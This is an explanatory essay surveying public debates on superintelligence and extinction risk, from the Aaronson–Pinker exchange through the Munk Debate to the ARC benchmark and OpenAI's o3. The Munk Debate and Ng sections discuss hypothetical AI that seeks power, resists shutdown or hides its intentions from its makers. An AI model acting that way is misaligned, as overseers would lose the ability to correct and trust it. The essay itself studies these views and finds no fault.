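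Aaronson admitted that he could not define superintelligence, but he thought nearly everyone would apply the term to a computer that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. In principle, it could work by simulating Einstein's brain, neuron by neuron. With von Neumann, Jane Austen and thousands of copies running at the same speed, such machines would soon dominate the world's intellectual life. Aaronson did not expect anyone to build AI this way, but he used the example to argue that whether superintelligence is achievable is an engineering question, not a philosophical one.

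Pinker replied that Einstein was not exceptional in many fields, and cited his call for a world government. He also argued that speed is of little use when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. If it takes *n* yes-or-no choices to specify a theory, a blind search must check 2ⁿ of them, and a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time. Aaronson answered in the comments that the simulated Einstein would not search blindly, but would have the real Einstein's talent for finding promising theories and would also run faster. This answer succeeds because Aaronson had not described a machine that searches blindly.

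Pinker's other point about speed was the familiar one that science has to wait for experiments. Suppose thinking takes up a share *p* of the time that a discovery needs. Thinking a thousand times faster then speeds up the whole by a factor of:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/1000}$$

Suppose thinking became a thousand times faster. If thinking takes up half the time spent on science, science would go only about twice as fast. If it takes up 90%, science would go about ten times as fast, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's guess of fiftyfold progress would require 98%. Astronomers tested general relativity during the solar eclipse of 1919, and a faster Einstein would have had to wait for an eclipse too. Pinker was right that a thousandfold gain in thinking would not bring a thousandfold gain in science. But a tenfold gain would still be enormous, and Aaronson had already acknowledged that his Einstein would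 have to wait for results.

In July Aaronson published a second round, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* The writer Sarah Constantin had noticed that Pinker defends *g*, the statistical factor that reflects how people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. She asked why nobody could extend that scale beyond the human range. Pinker answered that *g* describes differences among people, not how a mind works, much as an overall rating of cars does not explain engines. He added that computers had beaten people on some parts of IQ tests since the 1970s, which did not help anyone build a self-driving car. This is a good reason not to measure machines by IQ, but the sped-up Einstein example does not depend on IQ.

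Pinker then compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. He said that anyone could define those powers, and that he would use the word "superpower" if he met a real Superman. He expected never to meet one, because people had imagined the powers without understanding how they could work. Aaronson took this as a large change of position. He had thought Pinker was saying that nobody could even recognise a superintelligence, and Pinker now seemed to be saying only that none could exist. Aaronson saw no physical reason why one could not exist. He argued that the width of the birth canal and the body's energy supply limit the size of human brains, which did not evolve to do algebra.

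Pinker clarified that he meant the word corresponds to no single real phenomenon. He also doubted that anyone had a reason to build a machine that does everything, since a good driver need not be a good babysitter. Aaronson imagined a nineteenth-century skeptic asking why one device should play music, store books and do sums. He thought the skeptic would have given sound advice to engineers starting a century of work, but a bad argument that the computer was an incoherent idea. GPT-3 was already some evidence against Pinker's point about incentives, because OpenAI had found it worthwhile to train one model for many tasks.

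Neither man said exactly what would change his mind, but Aaronson came closer. He said to look at whether, by 2030, larger models would represent the world and themselves accurately, reject absurd premises, avoid contradicting themselves, and produce original proofs and scientific hypotheses. Some of the evidence came early, in July 2025, when experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote proofs that earned gold-medal scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, although those problems already had solutions.

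Pinker doubted that larger models would avoid the blunders Marcus and Davis had found, and on the published examples he was wrong. But he had said beforehand that avoiding them would not show that a model was approaching AGI, so the result did not oblige him to change his view. He also said that nobody was using GPT-3 to write a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. A year later, a New York judge fined two lawyers who had submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

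## 2022 to 2023: ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the public split over extinction risk

On 22 June 2023, four scientists met in a Toronto concert hall to debate whether AI threatened humanity's existence. Two of them, Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, had been superintelligence skeptics in the late 2010s. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than seven months earlier and GPT-4 in March, and the fear of extinction had since moved from blogs and comment threads to the front pages. Most of the skeptics kept their main views. Gary Marcus joined a call to pause AI development but still doubted that AI would kill everyone. Douglas Hofstadter, who had thought real machine understanding was very far off, decided it was close.

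### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, published the pause letter in late March 2023. Its signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to step in if the laboratories refused. They wanted to use the pause to write safety rules that outside experts could check. More than 1,000 people signed within days, including Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, but no major laboratory paused.

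The letter contained a specific demand and several reasons for it, including propaganda, lost jobs and the risk that people would lose control of civilisation. A person could therefore sign it without expecting superintelligence.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released the one-sentence extinction statement, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside other ...". The statement gave no other reason for concern and made no specific demand. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, among the signers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It notes that no leaders of Meta, LeCun's employer, had signed.

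Signers agreed that AI might cause human extinction and that reducing this risk deserved serious effort, but they did not commit to a probability, a date or a policy. One signer could fear a terrorist using AI to design a virus while another feared a machine that resists shutdown. Signers could also keep building more powerful systems, as the heads of the three companies did.

The press release went further than the statement, with a headline that put the risk "on scale with nuclear war". The signers had compared priorities, and a government can reasonably prioritize a danger it considers much less likely than nuclear war. The statement is good evidence that leading researchers took extinction seriously, but poor evidence of what they expected to happen.

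### Marcus signs one and not the other

Marcus signed the pause letter but declined to sign the extinction statement. "I'm not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now," he told AFP in June 2023, because the scenarios were not very concrete (CGTN, *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*, 2023). He was more worried that companies were building systems they could not control well. For example, he said, somebody might use AI to manipulate the markets, leading Americans to blame Russia and the conflict to escalate into nuclear war.

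In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, an essay from the week of the pause letter, Marcus wrote that he still did not think language models had much to do with AGI. He feared mediocre systems that millions of people would use and trust. His answers to the four questions were about the same as before, but he now wanted governments and companies to act more urgently.

He also asked the people who had signed the statement while building AGI, "why are you working on this at all?" The usual answer is that somebody less careful would build it anyway. That view can be sincere, but it also suits a company with a product to sell, and the statement's wording did not require anyone to choose between sincere belief and commercial interest.

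### Pinker, Brooks and Ng hold their ground

For 25 years, Steven Pinker had begun his introductory psychology course by showing that AI lacked common sense. In a February 2023 interview with the Harvard Gazette, *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?*, he said he had been terrified that ChatGPT would make that part of the lecture obsolete. He then asked it whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., was alive at noon, and ChatGPT replied that this had not been specified. Pinker concluded that it did not grasp that dead people stay dead.

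Pinker also admitted that he "would not have guessed" that a system trained on patterns in text could write the Gettysburg Address in the style of Donald Trump. In December, in Quillette's *There's Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History*, he discussed the linguist Noam Chomsky's argument that nobody could master grammar from examples alone, without innate constraints. ChatGPT distinguished "Tex is eager to please", where Tex does the pleasing, from "Tex is easy to please", where somebody else does. Pinker said he would have guessed that such learning was unlikely.

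In February Pinker still called AGI "incoherent", as incoherent as a "general machine", and said that devices would probably always exceed humans at some things and not at others. But the admission weakens one argument for that view. He had pictured the mind as a collection of devices, each with its own knowledge, and one training procedure had now produced grammar, verse and passable essays. He defended this picture partly by pointing out, correctly, that the models have built-in features for detecting relationships between distant words, although the same features also help a model write computer code.

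Pinker made his harshest remarks in an email exchange with the political writer Richard Hanania. In a paragraph that the economist Tyler Cowen reprinted in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), Pinker accused people who feared extinction of piling one doubtful assumption on another, and wrote that each step "exponentiates our ignorance". If a takeover requires five independent things to happen and each has a 50% chance, the chance of all five is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

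Pinker gave another version in December. He argued that if ten things can happen tomorrow, each of which can lead to ten more, and each of those to ten more, nobody should put much confidence in any one of the resulting thousand outcomes. This is a good answer to somebody who is sure how the disaster will happen, but it doesn't show that the total risk is small. If the thousand outcomes are equally likely and people lose control of AI in fifty of them, each of the fifty has a 0.1% chance, but the chance that one of them happens is 5%.

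He repeated his argument that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate, and added a new one. A machine that exterminated people to eliminate cancer would be "artificially stupid", he said, because intelligence means satisfying several goals at once. He thought this kind of stupidity was possible in deep learning, where engineers train a large neural network towards a goal and nobody can see how the network reaches it. He preferred hybrid systems whose goals and constraints engineers could inspect.

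Pinker conceded more here than in his remark about grammar. In 2018 he had relied on engineers to test what they built. Now his reassurance depended partly on their building something other than large neural networks, which the leading companies continued to build.

Rodney Brooks responded to GPT-4 within weeks in *What Will Transformers Transform?*, a March 2023 blog post named after the type of neural network behind the GPT models. "GPT-n cannot reason, and it has no model of the world," he wrote. He thought people were making the mistake he had described in 2017, of inferring general competence from a single performance. He described asking ChatGPT how to adapt some of his software to Apple's new M1 chip. It perfectly explained the method he had been following for more than ten years on the older Intel chips, but presented it as instructions for the M1.

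Brooks listed more than twenty techniques since the 1960s that people had taken as signs of imminent human-level intelligence. This was Oren Etzioni's argument about overrated mechanisms, but Brooks then questioned it. He asked whether, having been right to discount every earlier wave of enthusiasm, he was now just matching a pattern. "We'll have to see with time," he wrote. In May he told IEEE Spectrum that the language models were "a little surprising", as quoted in KOAA's *Researcher Rodney Brooks says current AI intelligence is overrated*. According to Futurism, he also said they were good at producing what an answer "should sound like".

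The flat claim that such models cannot reason has held up poorly, since the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 solved hard mathematical problems that GPT-4 could not. Brooks had qualified his view, writing that originality would have to come from "some other sort of engine" attached to a GPT, and people can disagree about whether a reasoning model's extra training counts as one. His complaint that the models gave wrong answers confidently has held up better.

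A week after the extinction statement appeared, Andrew Ng responded in his newsletter with *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023). He wrote that he respected Bengio and Hinton, but "I don't understand how it can lead to human extinction." He compared the fear to earlier panics, such as the belief that elevators would cause brain fever, but noted that this one had support from prominent scientists. The comparison leaves out nuclear weapons, which physicists warned about before any were built.

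In 2015 Ng had said the danger was as remote as overpopulation on Mars, but in 2023 he was not worried because he could not see how the harm would happen. He promised to consult people who could, and spoke with Hinton that month. In December he reported an experiment with GPT-4. He gave it a pretend function that would start a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and mentioned that humans were the main cause of them. He tried many different wordings, but GPT-4 never used the function and instead chose options such as a publicity campaign. The result is evidence against the worry that a machine would follow its instructions too literally, as in the flooded town example, but it did not test an agent with its own reasons to avoid shutdown.

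Etzioni and Kevin Kelly showed no alarm either. Etzioni told the *New York Times* in June 2023 that "hypothetical" was a polite word for talk of existential risk. In *Wired* in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Kelly described image-generating programs as creative partners and predicted that no artist would lose a job to them. This fits the many kinds of artificial mind he had expected in 2017, but it has little bearing on whether one machine could outdo people at everything.

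### Hofstadter, Hinton and Bengio change their minds

In January 2018 Hofstadter published *The Shallowness of Google Translate* in The Atlantic. He gave the program a passage about a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". In French the word for "his" or "her" agrees with the thing owned, not the owner, so the program produced "sa voiture et sa voiture", which lost the contrast. A person who understood the passage would have found another way to express it. Hofstadter thought machines would translate well only when they had ideas, emotions and experiences as people do, which he believed was "extremely far away".

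Douglas Hofstadter was still finding failures in GPT-3 in June 2022, when he published some of its answers to nonsensical questions in The Economist. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, it gave a date. In a podcast interview released in late June 2023, he said that his core beliefs were collapsing and that it felt as if the human race would soon be "left in the dust". He imagined that AI systems might become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches.

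Hofstadter gave the networks' design as his reason. He had argued for decades that thought depends on loops, in which a mind represents and responds to itself. In a GPT model, the signals for each new word pass through the network in one direction only, and he had not believed that anything so simple could produce what looked to him like thinking. The model does read its own previous words before adding the next, which is arguably a kind of loop. Hofstadter took the results as a sign that his picture of the mind might be wrong.

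Hofstadter changed his mind about the timeline. Long before 2023, he had feared that AI would succeed, as Mitchell's book and his 2022 emails with Pinker and Scott Aaronson showed. On takeover, he said only that it was conceivable that the machines would destroy humanity. In July 2023, he complained in The Atlantic that an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice sounded nothing like him.

Hinton makes a useful comparison because he had spent his career on neural networks and never doubted their potential. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and added, "Obviously, I no longer think that."

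Hinton changed his mind for two reasons, both from comparing computers with brains. Many identical copies of a digital network can each learn from different data and then share what they learned by copying their parameters, whereas people have to teach each other slowly, in words. He also estimated that GPT-4 had around a hundredth as many connections as a brain, yet knew far more than any one person. He had always assumed that the brain's way of learning was better, and now suspected that the computer's was. The first reason is a fact about digital machines, but the second compares only general knowledge, which a GPT model needs vastly more text than a person to acquire.

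Bengio had taken a middle position in the 2019 exchange with LeCun and Russell. According to Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* (2023), Bengio said in Toronto that he had long been convinced superintelligence was far away, but that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind. He now thought it might arrive in 5 to 20 years. With decades less time to prepare, he came to see the dangers he had named in 2019 as urgent.

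Pinker and Brooks had seen the same models as Bengio. Bengio had been confident largely because he thought superintelligence was far off, an estimate GPT-4 could change. Pinker was confident because he thought the idea of a general intelligence made no sense, and a better chatbot could do little to undermine that claim.

### The Munk Debate

The Toronto debate was part of a Canadian foundation's series in which the audience votes before and after each debate. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat", according to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023). Bengio and Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it. The moderator used Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers permanent destruction of humanity's future as well as extinction, so permanent loss of control could count even if nobody died.

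Von Wendt, who writes about AI risk and openly favoured the motion, summarised the speakers' positions. The table gives the main ones.

| | Tegmark | Bengio | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is superintelligence possible in the foreseeable future? | Yes | Yes, in 5 to 20 years | Yes, but important elements are missing | No |
| How likely is a catastrophe? | More than 10% | No figure of his own | As unlikely as an asteroid wiping us out | Negligible |
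| Would the machine seek power? | Yes | Yes | No, designers will make it docile | No, AI has no will of its own |
| Could malicious users cause a catastrophe? | Yes | Yes | No, the good guys will have better AI | No, AI adds little to existing threats |

Von Wendt initially reported that Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, saying that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety.

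Tegmark opened with technology's growing destructive power, from rocks to bombs to nuclear weapons, and described three ways that superhuman AI might end badly for people. Its goals might conflict with ours, a malicious person might use it, or companies and armies might hand it one decision after another because rivals who did so were winning. The third does not require a machine that wants to dominate, which made it a good choice against LeCun. Bengio added that nothing in science prevents machines from matching the brain, and that a machine that acquired the goal of preserving itself could take control from humans.

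Mitchell argued that such fears were speculation without scientific evidence. She repeated her 2019 objection to Russell's climate machine, which she now called the fallacy of dumb superintelligence. But as with Pinker's flooded town, a machine can understand a request without following it. One of her opponents remarked that a more intelligent Hitler would have been worse. Mitchell also said that terrorists could already find instructions for weapons online, and that talk of extinction drew attention away from disinformation and lost jobs. That last point is about priorities and could be correct even if the motion was true.

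She and LeCun disagreed with each other almost as much as with their opponents. LeCun accepted that superintelligence was coming and argued that engineers would make it safe, as they had made jet engines safe over decades. They would first build a machine about as smart as a mouse, check its behavior, correct it, and only then build a smarter one. Its objectives would include safety constraints and something like empathy. LeCun had published this design in 2022 and now gave it as the reason not to worry.

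Tegmark disputed the step-by-step part. He accepted that repeated correction works for most technologies but denied that it would work for one as powerful as superhuman intelligence. Engineers learned to build safe jet engines by studying the ones that failed, and each failure was limited to one aircraft. LeCun's plan works only if the serious faults appear while the machines are still weak. Some would, but a mouse-level machine cannot hide its intentions from its makers, so engineers could not learn from it how to catch a smarter machine that does. Tegmark's case has a gap too, since he has to assume that people could not recover from the first dangerous failure. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automatic summary, records one speaker's comparison of the debaters to people sailing towards a waterfall. Bengio is worried, Mitchell doubts that there is a waterfall,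 and the remaining attitude, in effect LeCun's, is that they will find a solution when they get closer.

LeCun responded to concerns about malicious users by arguing that good people far outnumber bad ones and would have more powerful AI. He pointed out that social networks already used AI to remove much of their hate speech automatically. The example suits harms that are tolerable in small amounts, such as a network missing one hateful post in twenty, but it may not apply to engineered viruses, where a health service could fail by missing just one.

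The two sides disagreed about who had the burden of proof. LeCun said that nobody can disprove science-fiction scenarios and that the risk was negligible. Bengio replied that there is no evidence for a teapot flying between Jupiter and Saturn, whereas everyone could see AI systems improving. As von Wendt recalled in the comments, Tegmark put the risk from an asteroid at about one in 100 million, so he and LeCun differed by a factor of at least ten million on the risk from AI. Neither had a method for calculating his estimate. One reader of the post admired LeCun for making a concrete prediction, that large language models would soon become obsolete, but more than three years later they were still at the centre of the strongest AI systems.

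Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Von Wendt first saw a result of 61% to 39%, which the organisers later corrected to 64% to 36%. Munk Debates declared LeCun and Mitchell the winners because the vote had swung three points their way, although nearly two thirds of voters still supported the motion.

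It isn't clear that the debate persuaded anyone. If nobody had changed their mind, but 58% of the motion's supporters and 66% of its opponents had answered the emailed second vote, the result would still have been 64% to 36%. It is also possible that more people changed their minds than the 3% of the audience Munk Debates (2023) announced, because three points is the net change. The totals would have been the same if 10% had moved to LeCun and Mitchell's side and 7% to Bengio and Tegmark's.

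## 2024: Chollet's case against language models and the o3 result

François Chollet had seen the same models that changed Douglas Hofstadter's mind, but he judged them by his ARC puzzles, and GPT-4 solved almost none of those. In June 2024 he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize, a contest with just over $1 million in prizes. The same day, he argued with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about whether language models would ever lead to AGI, in the episode *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*.

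### Language models as stores of programs

Chollet described a language model as a huge memory of small programs. Training compresses an enormous amount of text into a limited number of parameters, so the model stores reusable procedures, such as a way of solving word problems about fractions. A prompt retrieves the procedure that fits, and the model applies it to the new numbers. Chollet said that when no stored procedure fits, the model cannot build a new procedure from parts of old ones. He thought people do this every day, and he used the word "intelligence" only for this ability.

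He gave the example of the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. According to Chollet, language models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed at nine, which is no harder for a person who understands the method.

Chollet thought a larger model had more skill but no more intelligence. He expected scaling to keep improving performance and thought memorised procedures could automate almost any job that never changes, though he also predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years. He denied that scaling would lead to AGI, which he defined as the ability to master any new problem quickly from very little data. Many AI companies instead define AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work. Chollet could therefore expect language models to transform parts of the economy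 without counting that as progress towards AGI.

Patel replied that Google's Gemini 1.5 model had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers from a dictionary and a grammar book in its prompt. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its training data. This is a weak answer, because it could explain away any success. Patel also complained that Chollet said "learning" when a child mastered algebra and "memorization" when a model did. Chollet agreed that children memorise procedures too, but said the difference appears only when a problem is new.

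Chollet used ARC to test that difference. Each puzzle is new, requires little knowledge and has a short solution, so a model that could write even simple new programs should solve it. Patel suggested that the models failed because they received pictures as strings of numbers. Chollet answered that a model given extra training on some ARC tasks could solve small variations of them, so it could read the grids. That partly answers the doubt about GPT-3's score of zero, but the extra training may have taught the model to read grids.

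### What Chollet predicted

Chollet still wanted to combine neural networks with a search through possible programs, as he had suggested in 2019. The network would pick which programs to try first, much as a chess player calculates only the few moves that look promising.

Patel said his optimistic friends expected to add something similar to existing language models within a couple of years, by rewarding chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers, and thought this was fairly straightforward. Chollet called it "the very hard and unobvious part."

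Chollet also blamed OpenAI for delaying AGI by perhaps five to ten years. He said it had stopped publishing its methods, other laboratories had followed, and excitement over its models had drawn researchers and money away from other ideas. For that reason he called language models an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. He argued that AI had progressed faster in 2015 and 2016, with about a thousandth as many researchers. He offered no measure of progress, and nobody can observe the research that would otherwise have taken place.

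Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would score 80% on ARC within a year. If one did so without being trained on material designed to anticipate the test, he said, it would "quite possibly" be on track for AGI. He said he would change his mind about language models if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the spot to tasks unlike anything in its training data. He added that even a proper solution to ARC would not necessarily be AGI, though it would probably be a huge milestone.

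In August he took a firmer position in a talk at AGI-24, a conference in Seattle. According to Metacast's transcript, he hypothesized that a language model's performance depends purely on how familiar a task is, not on how complex it is. For months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the internet is full of the version of the question with equal weights. OpenAI had since fixed this. Chollet estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 people worked full time writing training data for language models, and said that a reworded question would soon break a model again. Gary Marcus had made much the same prediction about GPT-3.

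Chollet said there had been essentially no progress on these weaknesses in five years. He bet that the next breakthrough would come from an outsider while the large laboratories were training bigger models. But he was intrigued that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 21% on ARC when most other models scored between 5% and 9%. He said that if the score came from some real reasoning, developers might be able to scale that reasoning up.

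### Three ways to raise the score

The first method lets a language model guess many times and checks the guesses. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write about 2,000 Python programs for each puzzle. His software ran each program on the puzzle's example inputs and kept those that produced the right outputs. GPT-4o revised some that came close, and the successful programs then produced the answer. The examples come with the puzzle, so the software can check a program without knowing the hidden answer. If each program has a probability *p* of being right, the probability that at least one of *k* programs is right is:

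$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If GPT-4o solves a puzzle once in 1,000 attempts, a single program will almost certainly fail, but 2,048 programs have an 87% chance of including a correct one. If it solves the puzzle once in 100,000 attempts, the chance with 2,048 programs is only 2%. This helps explain why Greenblatt's score rose by about the same amount each time he doubled the number of programs, since each doubling brought slightly harder puzzles within reach. ARC Prize estimated in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that beating ARC this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle.

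Greenblatt's write-up, *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, gives results for part of the public tasks. ARC Prize measured his method at 43% on its semi-private tasks, the hidden set for commercial models. Melanie Mitchell explains in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that the organisers keep this set separate because they did not want the companies to see the private tasks.

Jeremy Berman, an entrepreneur, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write up to 500 programs per puzzle over several rounds. His software tested each batch on the puzzle's examples, and the best programs became the starting point for the next batch. He kept some variety among them so that the search would not get stuck on one idea. According to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), this method raised Claude's score from 14% to 53.6%.

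The second method, test-time training, changes the model while it takes the test. The software typically hides each example's output in turn and trains the model to predict it from the other examples, often adding rotated or recoloured copies of the grids. The adjusted model then answers the real question. Patel mentioned that Jack Cole, a leading ARC competitor, had reached 35% with a small model. Chollet replied that the model learned from each puzzle in this way, and that without this training it would score 1% or 2%. A team from MIT found a sixfold improvement from test-time training.

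Test-time training addressed Chollet's main complaint, that a language model learns nothing while in use. But the MIT team and a team from Cornell also trained their joint entry on 400,000 artificial ARC puzzles. Chollet had told Patel that training on enough generated puzzles to overlap with the hidden ones would defeat the purpose of the test. Nobody knows how much of their 47.5% score came from such overlap.

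The third method is a long chain of reasoning, as in OpenAI's o1. ARC Prize tested o1-preview, the first version, in September. The model scored 18% on the semi-private tasks and took 70 hours to finish the 400 public ones, which GPT-4o had finished in 30 minutes. ARC Prize thought long reasoning helped a model adapt, but concluded that OpenAI had moved from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning". ARC Prize predicted that systems like o1 would still struggle with problems that needed completely new reasoning.

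| System | Method | Semi-private score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct answer | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Direct answer | 14% |
| o1-preview | Long chain of reasoning | 18% |
| Greenblatt, with GPT-4o | Many programs, checked on the examples | 43% |
| MIT and Cornell | Training on each puzzle's examples | 47.5% |
| Berman, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Programs improved over several rounds | 53.6% |

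Later versions of o1 did better. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) reproduces a list by Knoop that gives 32% for o1 at its high setting and about 50% for o1 Pro.

The prize contest had stricter rules. Entries could run for at most 12 hours without internet access, and winners had to publish their methods. The first team to reach 85% would win $500,000. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. The team responsible, MindsAI, did not publish its method, so the $25,000 first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. Nobody won the $500,000, which the organisers took as strong evidence that a solution did not yet exist. They no longer thought that progress towards AGI had stalled, and called o1 the biggest step in generalization by a commercial model since GPT-2.

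### The o3 result

OpenAI announced its next reasoning model, o3, on 20 December 2024. ARC Prize had tested a preview and published the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), where Chollet gave his analysis. OpenAI chose two settings, which differed in how many attempts o3 made at each puzzle:

| | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
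| Score, 100 semi-private tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score, 400 public tasks | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Cost per semi-private task | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per semi-private task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

Using about 170 times as much computing roughly halved o3's failures on the semi-private tasks. The costs are rough estimates, because OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded a cost of $6,677 for the public tasks at the lower setting. ARC Prize's page now gives ten times that figure, apparently left over from an earlier price, though its current rate of $80 per million tokens implies about $8,900. People were cheaper at either setting, as ARC Prize had paid them about $5 per task.

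Chollet had told Patel that average people scored about 85%, which is why the prize threshold was set there. Patel doubted that the people tested, who were recruited through Amazon's crowd-work website, were typical. At its higher setting, o3 beat this average but scored below the two people who had checked the original hidden tasks, who got 97% and 98%. It could not win the prize because it was not open source and exceeded the contest's limits on computing power. Even at the higher setting, it failed about 9% of the public tasks, some 35 puzzles, which Chollet described as straightforward for people.

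OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks, about 300 puzzles. Chollet had published those tasks for developers to use, and they were separate from the semi-private ones. He had warned about training on millions of generated puzzles, and this was far fewer, but OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without the training.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 is only a partial substitute for that comparison. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) describes it as a different model, with less computing power per question and no direct training on ARC. The model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. At high, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks, too few for a fair score. Because the two models differed in several ways, nobody can say how much of the drop was due to the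 missing ARC training. But 53% was about ten times GPT-4o's score, so that training cannot account for the whole advance.

### What Chollet conceded and how he explained it

Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had not encountered before, arguably at close to human level on ARC. "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3," he wrote. He said it had overcome the basic limitation of language models, their inability to recombine knowledge while solving a problem.

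Chollet did not call o3 AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. He said people would know AGI had arrived when they could no longer create tasks that were easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. He also expected o3 to score under 30% on a harder version of ARC due in 2025.

Chollet's explanation still treated a language model as a store of programs. Earlier models, in his account, retrieved one program and ran it. He thought o3 wrote new programs in ordinary language, as chains of reasoning, and searched among them using a second model that rated how promising they were. This was close to the combination he had recommended in June, with two differences. A computer can run a Python program and check whether it reproduces the examples, but only another model can evaluate a program written in English, and its evaluation may be wrong. He also believed that o3 depended on chains of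 reasoning that people had written and labelled, so it could not learn to reason by itself the way AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learns a board game.

Chollet acknowledged that he was guessing, since OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked. The test figures fit a simpler explanation, that the extra computing power at the higher setting went into more attempts rather than longer ones. On the semi-private tasks, o3 generated about 56,000 word fragments per attempt at both settings. Some procedure still had to choose between the answers, and o3 may have searched within each attempt, but the figures give no direct evidence of such a search.

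### Whether o3 contradicted his earlier claims

Chollet's forecast was wrong. He had said a language model might reach 80% within a year but doubted it would, and o3 passed that mark in six months at its higher setting.

Chollet was further off about the difficulty. Patel's friends had expected developers to reward successful chains of reasoning on top of a language model, and Chollet had called that kind of ability hard and unobvious. OpenAI released o1-preview three months later. ARC Prize first judged that o1 was still fitting a curve to data, but by December Chollet was writing that the whole o series had supplied the missing ability. He had also bet on an outsider, but the breakthrough came from OpenAI, the company he had accused of delaying AGI.

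By December, o3 had also refuted Chollet's claim that language models cannot recombine what they know, if reasoning models count as language models, as they do on the usual definition. Chollet, however, treated o3 as a new kind of system built around a language model. His claim still holds on that reading, but it is much less useful as a warning to developers, because OpenAI added the missing ability within months.

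Chollet's refusal to call o3 AGI was consistent with his statement to Patel in June that solving ARC would not necessarily amount to AGI. He had also said what would change his mind about language models, and when something close to it happened, he acknowledged it publicly within hours. He later moved his forecast for AGI earlier.

Some readers thought the result had overturned more than a forecast. The AI newsletter Interconnects noted that people had still expected ARC to be extremely hard in June, and that this view had "totally flipped on its head". In 2025 somebody posted the Seattle talk on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, and a reader asked how much of it was now out of date. The poster thought it was still very relevant, and cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI experts thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce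 AGI. The survey appeared in March 2025, when "current approaches" could already include reasoning models, so it is unclear how many of the experts doubted the kind of system that had just succeeded on ARC.

Chollet replied to such readers that o3 had proved "architecture is everything". He argued that nobody could have got these scores by putting more computing power into GPT-4, and GPT-4o's score of 5% supports him. This is a good reply to anyone who believed that size alone was enough, but not to Patel's friends, who had said in June that scaling was not enough and that developers would soon add the rest.

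## 2025 to 2026: harder versions of ARC and the complaint that the test keeps changing

ARC Prize published a harder version of ARC, called ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. François Chollet had expected o3 to score under 30% on it, and the version of o3 OpenAI released to the public scored 3%. A year later ARC Prize published ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. In September 2026 an OpenAI model scored nearly perfectly on those games under one set of test conditions. ARC Prize did not call the model AGI, and began to consider what the next test should measure.

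### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

ARC-AGI-2 kept the coloured grids and unstated rules of the first version. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) listed the faults they wanted to fix. One was the first version's vulnerability to brute-force search, which the 2020 contest had exposed. Another was that the organisers had used the same 100 hidden tasks in four contests and returned about 10,000 scores to contestants, each of which revealed a little about the tasks.

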